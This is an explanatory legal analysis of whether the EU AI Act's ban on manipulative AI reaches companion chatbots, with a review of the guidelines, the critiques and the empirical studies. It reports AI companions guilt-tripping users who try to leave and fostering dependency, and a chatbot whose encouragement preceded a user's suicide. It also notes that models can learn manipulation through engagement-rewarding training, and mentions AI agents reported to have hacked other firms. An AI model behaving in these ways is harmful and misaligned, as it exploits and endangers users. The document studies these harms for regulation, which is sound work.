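# Does the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI reach AI companions?

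## What does the ban prohibit, and where do the Commission's guidelines place AI companions?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Most of its rules set conditions on how companies may sell or use AI systems, but Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright. The first ban, in Article 5(1)(a), covers AI that manipulates or deceives people into seriously harmful behaviour.

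AI companions, such as Replika and Character.AI, are chatbots designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant over a long period. Legal scholars argue that the ban misses the influence of these products, which is slight in any one conversation but builds up over months. Such influence can be called "low-grade manipulation", though the Act does not use the term. Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that nobody designed the Act with people forming relationships with chatbots in mind. Whether the ban reaches companions therefore depends on a few general phrases and on how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets them.

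### AI companions and the Act's tiers of risk

Like a general chatbot, a companion runs on a large language model, but its provider builds it for personal and emotionally engaging conversation. Users can customise the character and often become strongly attached to it. Providers commonly offer free conversation and sell subscriptions for extra features, so they have a commercial interest in keeping users coming back. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) write in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that use has risen sharply in recent years, above all among the young. They also note reports of companions drawing children into sexualised conversations or prompting them to harm themselves. The EU has no law specific to companions, so only general laws such as the AI Act regulate them.

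The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers. Article 5 bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, may go on the market if they meet a long set of requirements. Systems with a transparency risk are subject to disclosure duties, and all other systems have almost no duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine banned practices. The ninth is AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

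An ordinary companion belongs in the transparency tier, so its provider must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine. A companion that works from typed messages does not count as high-risk "emotion recognition", even if it responds to users' moods, because the definition, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Unless a companion has some separate high-risk use, either it is illegal or its provider has to do little more under this Act than tell users that it is not human.

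The Act places most of these duties on the provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. The duties apply whether or not that company is based in the EU.

### The conditions of Article 5(1)(a) and (b)

For Article 5(1)(a) to apply, four conditions must hold together:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
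2. The system deploys subliminal techniques (ones that work beyond a person's awareness), purposefully manipulative techniques or deceptive techniques.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The result causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

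The ban also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats this link as effectively a fifth condition and describes the overall threshold as high.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like Article 5(1)(a), it requires material distortion and significant harm, but it applies to systems that exploit the vulnerability, whatever technique they use. It also does not require an impaired informed decision, on the reasoning that children and other vulnerable people are less able to make such decisions. A violation is therefore much easier to establish under Article 5(1)(b) when a companion's user is twelve years old. Within the ban, only Article 5(1)(a) protects adults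 with none of the listed vulnerabilities.

### How the Commission reads the conditions

The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative techniques" or "significant harm". The fullest official interpretation is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The February text was formally a draft, though the Commission had approved its content. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) dates the enactment to July 2025, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists all official language versions as available from 29 July. The passages on manipulation start at paragraph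 58 of the February text.

**Intent.** The European Commission reads "purposefully" more broadly than the word suggests. Under paragraph 67 of its guidelines, a technique qualifies if it is designed to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, or if it "objectively" aims to do so, even if nobody intends harm. The system may even have learned the technique by itself. A model can pick up manipulation from training data full of examples, or from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours whatever earns high ratings. If a provider rewards a companion's model for long conversations, the model could plausibly learn to make users feel guilty for leaving, even though no employee asked for that.

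Under paragraph 69, the Commission does not treat a technique as purposefully manipulative if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. These precautions include safe design, testing before release, user controls and clear information about what the system can and cannot do. A provider that never tested for dependency would presumably struggle to rely on this exception. It is harder to determine what "incidental" means for a product whose income depends on engagement, and the guidelines do not address this.

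Telling users that a companion is a machine does not necessarily exempt it from the ban either. *Recital 29*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends manipulation to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. The Commission accepts that labels reduce the risk of deception, but adds in a footnote that labelled chatbots may still distort behaviour in some contexts, and that the ban could then apply if its other conditions are met.

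Distortion seems to be the condition that slight influence is most likely to fail, because the European Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour. An "appreciable" impairment substantially reduces a person's ability to decide for themselves and "goes beyond minor or negligible impacts". Lawful persuasion stays outside the ban, even when it appeals to emotion, if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to judge.

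In other respects the Commission reads the ban broadly. An authority need not show that a system has already distorted anyone's behaviour, only that it is capable of doing so and that the effect is likely. In paragraph 84, the Commission says that the timing of the harm does not matter, and gives addiction-like behaviour as an example. It also describes a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise without rest or water until they suffer a heart attack or another serious health problem. The Commission would apply the ban even though the provider meant only to promote healthy living.

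A small difference in wording between the Act and the Commission's guidelines may matter more for companions. Article 5(1)(a) refers to causing people to take "a decision" they would not otherwise have taken. In paragraphs 77 and 78 of the guidelines, the Commission widens this to behaving in a way, or taking a decision, that they would otherwise have avoided. Someone who gradually comes to spend every evening with a companion over six months has arguably made no single decision to do so. The wider wording covers that person much more clearly, but the guidelines are not binding, and a court could apply the narrower wording.

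Authorities should normally assess how a system affects the behaviour of an "average" individual in the affected group, a standard the Commission takes from EU consumer law. Under paragraph 81, they can examine specific individuals instead when the average is hard to apply, for instance because the manipulation is closely tailored to each person. A companion that remembers a user's worries and adapts to them fits that description well. For companions, authorities may therefore normally examine specific individuals, although the Commission does not say so.

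**Harm.** The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. It acknowledges in paragraph 88 that psychological harm may build up over time and may not be apparent at first, and also that it is harder to measure. To decide whether harm is significant, authorities should look at:

- its severity, including "objective and observable effects";
- the context and the cumulative effect of repeated actions;
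- its scale and intensity;
- the vulnerability of the people affected;
- how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed.

Short-lived and reversible effects weigh less, unless they occur frequently.

Accumulated harm therefore counts, at least in principle. But paragraph 91 also requires the individual effects to be material and significant "in each case". The most natural reading of the two statements together is that many small effects on one person can add up to significant harm, but trivial effects on each of a million people cannot. The number of people affected is still relevant once the harm to individuals is serious. On that reading, a companion that leaves all of its users slightly lonelier stays legal, while one that gradually makes some of them ill may be prohibited.

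The legal basis for counting accumulated harm is also slightly weaker than it looks. *Recital 29* refers to "harms that may be accumulated over time", but the phrase comes just after a sentence about exploiting vulnerable people, the subject of Article 5(1)(b). A provider could argue that the phrase applies only to that provision. The Commission evidently disagrees, since it cites the recital when discussing cumulative effects under Article 5(1)(a). The recital's wording gives the Commission some support, because it includes harm to groups of persons, which only Article 5(1)(a) expressly mentions.

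On causation, the European Commission considers whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. Harm does not count if it comes from causes outside the system that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen. Paragraph 96 gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the provider knows nothing about. Providers of AI companions would probably use this defence, since some people presumably turn to a companion because they are already lonely or unhappy. The defence is weaker if the provider markets the product to lonely people or if the user has told the companion about the problem.

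In paragraph 57, the Commission concludes that all the Article 5 bans should be "interpreted narrowly", because breaches carry the highest fines in the Act and interfere most with the freedoms of others. But in paragraph 93 it calls for a "comprehensive approach" to harm that includes indirect as well as immediate effects. An authority that wanted to act against an AI companion could cite paragraph 93, and the provider would cite paragraph 57 in response.

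### Two companions on either side of the line

The guidelines contain two examples that concern companions for a general audience.

| | Paragraph 88 | Paragraph 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions, and uses emotional cues | Human-like, with "affective computing" (software that detects or simulates emotion) |
| Effect on users | Influences feelings and opinions, creates emotional dependence and encourages addiction-like behaviour | Makes users more engaged |
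| Harm | Potentially significant, such as suicidal behaviour or a risk of harming others | Serious harm, unhealthy attachment and dependency are not reasonably likely |
| What it illustrates | Psychological harm under Article 5(1)(a) | Systems outside the ban |

The two products could share most of their code. Both are human-like, influence the user's emotions and hold the user's attention. They differ in their likely outcome, so a provider cannot tell from a list of features whether its product is prohibited. It has to predict or measure how months of use affect people. Paragraph 134 helps little with the prediction because it describes the lawful companion mainly by the absence of the harm the provider is trying to predict.

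The European Commission's examples also leave out many plausible cases between suicidal behaviour and mere engagement, such as a user who sleeps badly, sees friends less and feels unable to stop, but is in no danger. Whether the ban covers that user depends partly on whether dependency is itself a harm or only a possible cause of one. In paragraph 88, the Commission treats it as a cause, with suicidal behaviour as the resulting harm. In paragraph 134, it lists unhealthy attachment and dependency alongside serious psychological harm as things that a lawful companion must not be likely to cause. The wording in paragraph 134 would bring far more products under the ban, although it is loose enough that a court might not rely on it much. The Commission calls all its examples "merely indicative" and requires an assessment of each case.

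The guidelines are clearer about children. Paragraph 116, on Article 5(1)(b), describes a system that simulates human emotional responses in ways that foster unhealthy attachment in children, manipulate how long they spend using it and distort their understanding of real relationships. The Commission names increased anxiety and dependency there as psychological harms in themselves. It also recommends a precautionary approach where the effects on vulnerable groups are uncertain, and notes that a risk acceptable for adults is often unacceptable for children. It still allows legitimate efforts to keep young users engaged, if these respect their autonomy and do not lead to significant harm.

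Loneliness is an obvious weakness for an AI companion to exploit, but it does not by itself bring an adult under Article 5(1)(b). Under paragraph 109 of the Commission's guidelines, loneliness is not a "specific social or economic situation", because anyone may experience it. The Commission adds that Article 5(1)(a) may cover its exploitation instead. That provision is harder to satisfy, because a complainant must identify a manipulative technique and show an appreciable impairment of informed choice. A lonely adult who is also elderly or disabled may have a claim under Article 5(1)(b) if the system exploits a vulnerability that comes from age or disability.

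### Enforcement

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, including to systems that were already on the market. Since 2 August 2025, companies that breach it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission takes the view that the bans have direct effect, meaning that people affected by a banned practice can rely on them in a national court and ask for an interim injunction without waiting for a regulator to act.

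When the Commission wrote the guidelines, market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product safety, were responsible for enforcement against companies. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since moved part of that task to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now has sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and of those integrated into very large online platforms or search engines. These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

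Which regulator oversees an AI companion depends on corporate structure. The AI Office oversees companies that build a companion on their own general-purpose model, as well as providers of companions that form part of a very large social network. A national authority oversees a start-up that uses another firm's model, even if its companion affects users in the same way.

Some of those national authorities may not be ready. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which body would serve as their single point of contact. The deadline was August 2025. The AI Office has opened a complaints tool for cases within its own remit, but its procedural rules were still a draft in October 2026. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft would set a five-year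 limit for imposing fines, which certain investigative steps would restart, up to a maximum of ten years.

As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have applied Article 5(1)(a) to an AI companion. The dispute covered in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) does not involve companions. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Italy fined Replika €5 million, but under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*.

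## Why do critics say the ban misses slow, subtle manipulation?

Legal scholars began criticising the ban in 2021, when it was still a proposal. Lawmakers later changed several of the phrases the scholars had objected to, so some of the objections apply only to old drafts. The remaining objections mostly concern what an authority or a victim would have to prove.

### Harm that builds up

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 was in most respects narrower than today's ban. Outside a few vulnerable groups, it covered only subliminal techniques, and only if someone used them "in order to" distort behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, predicted that this might have little practical impact. They argued that harm can accumulate "without a single event tripping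 a threshold of seriousness", which also makes it difficult to prove. They compared the draft unfavourably with domestic abuse law, which increasingly considers patterns of control as well as separate assaults. The comparison suits AI companions, because remarks that discourage a user from seeing friends may add up to harm over a year even if each one is trivial.

Lawmakers partly addressed this criticism. Recital 29 now mentions harms that accumulate over time, and the final ban includes harm to groups, which the draft left out. But the final text also requires "significant harm" where the draft required only "harm", so an authority may now add up many small effects, but the total must be higher than under the draft.

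The recital also doesn't explain how to add up harm over time. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, acknowledge that the Commission's guidelines accept gradual harm. But they find little guidance on assessing it case by case, and suspect that this is not an oversight. They think the law handles one-off injuries well, where the cause is close to the effect, but dependency develops differently from person to person and has no obvious starting point. If someone talks to a companion for three hours every night, an authority has no official measure for deciding when that enthusiasm has become harmful.

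Taimur (2025) argues in *Manipulative Matchmaking* that Article 5(1)(a) can apply before harm occurs, because it tests the likely outcome of a design rather than proven harm to a particular user. The Act's phrase "reasonably likely to cause" supports this reading. On that basis, Taimur thinks the ban could cover dating apps such as Tinder and Hinge, whose unpredictable rewards and emotionally framed notifications keep people swiping. The same reasoning would apply to an AI companion that encourages compulsive use.

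Taimur concedes, though, that regulators would still have to show clearly that a design causes specific psychological harms, which is hard when the effects are gradual. They would need evidence about users in general rather than one user's history. The American lawsuit that Taimur discusses has not tested the idea either. Users sued Match Group, the owner of both apps, in February 2024 over allegedly addictive design, but in December a court sent the case to arbitration without ruling on the substance.

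Taimur lists influence outside conscious awareness as a requirement in every case, which makes the ban's conditions look harder to meet than they are. The Act requires this only for subliminal techniques, so a companion that openly flatters or pleads with its users can still meet the ban's condition on techniques.

### Feelings and habits

Article 5(1)(a) bans a technique only if it leads people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Teo and colleagues object that this treats a relationship as a transaction. A companion may change how a user feels, whom they confide in and how they spend their evenings without leading them to any identifiable decision. They also distinguish influencing thoughts from distorting behaviour. Experiments have shown that language models can influence thoughts, but it is unclear at what point this becomes distorting behaviour.

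The test closely resembles one in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. That directive concerns "transactional" decisions, which helps explain why the wording fits purchases better than friendships. But the Commission interprets the directive broadly. Krook (2025) points out in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Commission's guidance suggests an unfair practice may include getting someone to spend more time on a website. By analogy, a user's choice to stay in a conversation for another hour because a companion begged them not to leave could count as a decision under the AI Act.

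The Commission's guidelines on the ban accept changes in behaviour as well as decisions, and their examples include influence on opinions and addiction-like behaviour. The objection is therefore much weaker against the guidelines than against the Act itself. Providers could argue from the drafting history, however, that the EU considered protecting opinions and decided against it. *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions*, a doctoral dissertation in law (Boine, 2025), describes a version of the proposal that leaked in April 2021. It would have banned certain systems that cause a person to "form an opinion" to their detriment, but the Commission removed those words before publication. Still, a leaked draft carries little legal weight, and "distorting the behaviour" is broad enough to include habits.

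Another part of the test is harder to meet: the technique must appreciably impair the user's ability to make an informed decision. Someone who understands exactly what a companion is and returns every night because it is comforting may not lack any information. An authority would then have to argue that attachment itself impairs the decision. Recital 29 helps with that argument because it covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. No court has yet accepted or rejected the argument.

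### Intent, causation and the Belgian case

Krook tests the ban against a death that the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported in March 2023. A man who was already in despair about climate change had talked intensively for six weeks with Eliza, a chatbot from Chai Research. It reinforced his pessimism, told him falsely that his wife and children were dead, and promised that he and it would live together in heaven. When he voiced reservations about dying, it asked why he had not done it sooner. He then killed himself. His widow believes he would still be alive without those conversations. According to Krook, nobody brought a criminal or civil case, so no court has examined her account.

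Krook writes that, on one reading, Article 5(1)(a) prohibits exactly this. But Krook considers the bar "exceptionally high" because of intent and causation.

The argument about intent is that Chai Research wanted an engaging, friendly product. It may also have wanted the user's attention, but his death would not have served that aim. Intent matters less under the final Act than Krook suggests. The paper describes the ban as requiring an "objective" of distorting behaviour, but the adopted text says "the objective, or the effect". The paper also bases its account of intent on Recital 16 of a 2023 European Parliament draft. Under the corresponding Recital 29 of the final Act, and under the guidelines, a provider need not have intended the harm, so it is irrelevant to the ban whether Chai Research wanted to hurt anyone.

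It is still unclear whether Eliza used a manipulative technique or merely continued a dark conversation that the user had started. Krook argues that chatbots build trust by mirroring a user's words and mood, and that companies have a financial reason to encourage this because it keeps people engaged. A provider would reply that any manipulation was incidental, which can be a defence under the guidelines if the company took suitable precautions. Boine proposes a stricter rule, under which a company is responsible for how its system behaves when people use it as intended, and only outside interference such as hacking counts as an excuse. This seems right for companions, because people ordinarily use them for long, intimate conversations. But it is only a proposed reading, and a careful provider could still cite the guidelines against it.

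Chai Research would have had trouble showing that it was careful. After the death, it added a message directing users to support services, but *La Libre* then found that Eliza still recommended forms of self-harm before the message appeared.

Krook's stronger point is about causation. The man was ill before the conversations became intense and might have died anyway, so it is difficult to attribute his death to the chatbot alone. A provider could also argue that the conversations were too abstract or religious to have caused anything. Krook suggests asking instead whether the chatbot contributed, and cites the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old. Instagram and Pinterest had recommended large amounts of material about self-harm to her, and in 2022 the coroner found that she died from self-harm while suffering from both depression and the effects of harmful material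 online.

Krook overstates the inquest's legal weight by calling it a precedent. An inquest establishes how someone died, not who is liable, and a British coroner's conclusion does not bind courts in the EU. The inquest does show that an official body can reason sensibly about accumulated influence on someone who was already unwell. Article 5(1)(a) does not require the AI system to be the only cause of harm. The guidelines exclude outside causes that the provider could not reasonably have foreseen, but Krook argues that this kind of harm is foreseeable now that the Eliza case is public. That argument is much stronger against a company selling companions today than against Chai Research in early 2023.

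How much the problem matters also depends on who brings the case. A regulator can argue that a design is reasonably likely to cause significant harm across its users without proving why one man died. A bereaved family seeking compensation would normally have to prove what happened to him, and a history of illness would be a serious obstacle. If the illness amounted to a disability, Article 5(1)(b) might be easier to use, though it too requires a likely causal link to significant harm.

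### The assumption of a rational user

Boine's more basic objection is that the ban rests on a mistaken idea of how people decide. She groups definitions of manipulation by whether they describe it as bypassing someone's reason, tricking them or pressuring them. In her view, the AI Act follows the first kind, which assumes that informed people normally choose by reasoning and that manipulation interrupts this process. She cites research showing that people are prone to systematic biases, respond to irrelevant circumstances and often invent reasons for choices they have already made. If so, it is hard to say what an "unimpaired" decision would look like.

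The assumption also creates a drafting problem, which Boine takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Robert Noggle. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence would include many practices that most people accept, such as much advertising, but limiting it to influence that bypasses reasoning altogether would leave out a lot of real manipulation.

For companions, the Act's division of people into the vulnerable and everyone else matters more. Boine compares a companion to someone who is at once a therapist, a romantic partner and a large corporation with its own financial interests, and suggests that anybody would be vulnerable to that combination. A user who subscribed freely may no longer be free to leave after falling in love. Teo and colleagues similarly describe "emergent vulnerabilities", which are weaknesses that arise during the relationship. The law usually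 protects people whose weaknesses it can list beforehand, such as youth or disability. A healthy adult who becomes dependent on a companion has a vulnerability that the product helped to create, but Article 5(1)(b) does not list it.

I think this last point is sound, but part of Boine's wider criticism is out of date. She spends several pages on subliminal techniques, which dominated the 2021 proposal. The Commission's example was an inaudible sound that makes lorry drivers drive for too long. Boine answers that subliminal influence works only under narrow conditions, such as when someone is already thirsty and choosing between two drinks. The final Act added manipulative and deceptive techniques, so the ban no longer depends on subliminal influence. The ban also needs some standard to separate manipulation from persuasion, and Boine's evidence does not show that judges could not apply this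 one.

Boine also sees some use in the ban. She argues that it already makes Replika and companions such as Chai and Character.AI illegal. As evidence of significant harm, she cites Replika users who reportedly attempted suicide after an update removed romantic interactions, and a British man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot encouraged him. The first example fits the ban awkwardly, because the immediate cause of the users' distress was the loss of a feature. An authority would have to show that manipulation had created their attachment.

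Boine still thinks lawmakers should have dropped the harm requirement, because most of the harms companions cause are hard to measure. These positions are compatible, since the ban may cover a product with a documented link to deaths but miss the product's effects on most of its users.

### Attachment to a known machine

The AI Act's main rule for ordinary companions is that users must know they are talking to a machine. Krook argues that this rule does little to prevent attachment. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built the original ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements back into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it, even though they knew it was a program. Krook compares the effect to a magic show, where the audience knows it is watching a trick and falls for it anyway.

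Krook also suggests that labels may deepen trust. A study funded by Meta found that people trusted an application more when they were notified that it used AI. But other studies that Krook cites found that people trusted advice less when they knew an algorithm had produced it, so this claim is uncertain. The claim that labels fail to prevent attachment has better support, since users bond with Replika even though it is openly described as an AI friend. Teo and colleagues add that a label has limited value if the chatbot behaves like a human. They would prefer companies to explain how they train and adjust their companions, and what the risks are.

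This objection is to the disclosure rule, not the ban, because the Commission already accepts that a labelled chatbot can be prohibited. But it makes the ban's limits more serious, since a companion that narrowly avoids prohibition faces little under the Act except a disclosure duty that may not address the problem. Krook considers moving therapeutic chatbots into the high-risk tier, but thinks such a change is unlikely so soon after the Act's adoption. A chatbot that qualifies as a medical device can already be high-risk. Replika avoids this by stating that it is not a medical device provider, even though many people use it to improve their mental health.

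### The case for a narrow ban

The best general defence of Article 5(1)(a) is that a ban should be hard to trigger. It takes a product off the market and carries the highest fines in the Act, so companies need to know in advance what is illegal. Teo and colleagues observe that most documented interactions with companions have not been harmful, and that users' experiences range from better mental health to alleged links to deaths. They conclude that a ban cannot depend on individual experience. The same evidence is also a reason to keep the threshold high, because a low one could take companions away from people who benefit from them.

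Another defence of the ban is that other laws should deal with lesser manipulation. The Commission took this position in a 2021 working document, which Boine quotes. It had considered banning other manipulative practices, such as exploitative profiling, but decided that data protection law, consumer law and the planned Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, would deal with them. The UCPD does not require significant harm. Under that directive, a misleading or aggressive practice can be unlawful if it is likely to make the average consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius complained that the draft ban added little to the directive, but a defender could reply that a ban need not repeat what consumer law already does.

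I find this persuasive as an argument about the ban, but it defends EU law as a whole only if other laws cover what the ban misses. Boine notes that the Digital Services Act's rules on manipulative design apply only to online platforms, which would leave out many one-to-one companion apps. The UCPD protects commercial choices. The AI Act also covers other choices, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that its harm requirement removed much of that benefit. Krook reviewed data protection, consumer and medical device law and found only limited protection, especially for adults with no mental illness or other recognised vulnerability.

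Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention an alternative to a harm test. Canada's privacy law lets companies use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. A similar standard could cover slight, repeated manipulation without proof of injury. But it would be less predictable, a considerable drawback in a rule with such high fines.

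## Do the known effects of companions meet the legal tests?

The evidence on AI companions varies in strength across the four conditions of Article 5(1)(a). It is good on manipulative techniques, weaker on distorted behaviour, and weakest on significant harm, where most studies find small average effects or none.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user. After four exchanges, it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each app. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. Manipulative replies included appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss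 something, and role-played physical restraint.

PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The average for these five was 37.4%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave none.

This is the best available evidence on the ban's condition about techniques. The replies come just after the user says what they want and push against it, which fits the Commission's description of undermining autonomy. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether developers wrote this behaviour in or the models learned it, but that makes little difference under the guidelines. Flourish's result suggests that providers can avoid manipulative goodbyes, so the others would find it harder to call theirs incidental. The tactics fit the Act's "purposefully manipulative" category better than the "subliminal" one, to which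 the researchers liken them, because users can read every word.

The audit used fresh conversations, so it shows an app's default behaviour, not what a companion says after six months. Many sessions also end without a farewell. The researchers found an explicit goodbye in only 12% to 23% of real conversations with three chatbots.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies at random. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a neutral reply, 42 seconds after a guilt-inducing one ("I exist solely for you, remember?") and 98 seconds after a promise of "one more thing". Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra time, but curiosity did in the case of "one more thing". Anger made people write more but did not explain how long they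 stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of these, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

The participants briefly did something they had just said they did not want to do, so the experiment is directly relevant to material distortion. But the Commission excludes minor effects, and an extra 26 or even 82 seconds, with an exit button on the screen, looks minor. The experiment cannot show whether the effect recurs every day, grows with attachment or fades once people recognise the trick. Guilt may well work better in a long relationship with a companion than in a single chat with an unfamiliar one. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle.

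In a further experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges. They rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Yet the promise of "one more thing", which had kept people in the conversation longest, made them no more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others. Providers therefore have little commercial reason to drop it.

Tests of other behaviour support the same conclusion. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI using profiles of vulnerable users for a 2026 report with BEUC, the European consumer organisation. It found that Replika had strong guardrails but fostered dependency, that Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content without protections, and that My AI limited some features for young people but still raised concerns. In one exchange, Replika agreed to be the user's girlfriend and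 said it had thought about asking the same thing. This false statement about its own past is relevant to the ban's reference to deceptive techniques, though a provider would call it role-play that the user had invited.

Boine also presents a case study of companions and describes harms ranging from emotional distress to severe psychological manipulation. Case studies and product tests can establish that an app is capable of such behaviour, which is part of what an authority must show, but not how often it happens or how it affects users over time.

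### What happens over weeks and months

The most useful trial for the harm condition is in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). It randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a language model adjusted to be more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and apparently invested in the user. The trial lasted four weeks, with a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and raised their interest in future AI companionship by about as much. The warmer versions had no discernible average effect on emotional or social health.

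The averages hid differences between people. Kirk and colleagues tracked how much each participant liked the AI and how much they wanted it, measuring wanting by sadness at parting. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal that dependency is forming. This pattern appeared in one more person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and in one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics, as they usually are with a companion.

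Wanting something more while liking it less is probably the closest this research comes to measuring impaired choice, so it could help an authority show that the distortion condition is met. It is less useful for showing harm, because the pattern is a statistical profile, not a diagnosis, and Kirk and colleagues did not find that the people who showed it became ill.

A provider would prefer to cite *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025). It randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. In a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of respondents in the Replika group had kept using it, while 62% of those in the word-game group had kept playing. This counts against the idea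 that ordinary people quickly become hooked on Replika. However, the trial was too small to rule out modest effects, and its participants had not chosen for themselves to use a companion.

Some studies find benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as a conversation with a human stranger. It also cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion reported better well-being than students without one. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Researchers randomly assigned 296 new university students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better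 than the journal. However, a chatbot's failure to reduce loneliness does not amount to significant harm.

The more worrying results concern heavy or prolonged use, and they are harder to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less, even after adjusting for their levels at the start. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and ChatGPT is not a dedicated companion.

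*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed actual companion users for much longer, surveying 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reaching 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, more engaged users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Both associations were small. The researchers measured in-person contact only at the second survey, so they cannot tell whether the companion displaced friends or a lack of friends led people to the companion. Heavy users were also less likely to answer the second survey, so the study may have missed some of the worst cases. About a quarter of those who did answer had stopped using the chatbots, which suggests that many people can leave.

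The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a similar study by Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. Folk told 404 Media that chatbot use and loneliness had a "reciprocal relationship", but warned that other changes in people's lives could be causing both.

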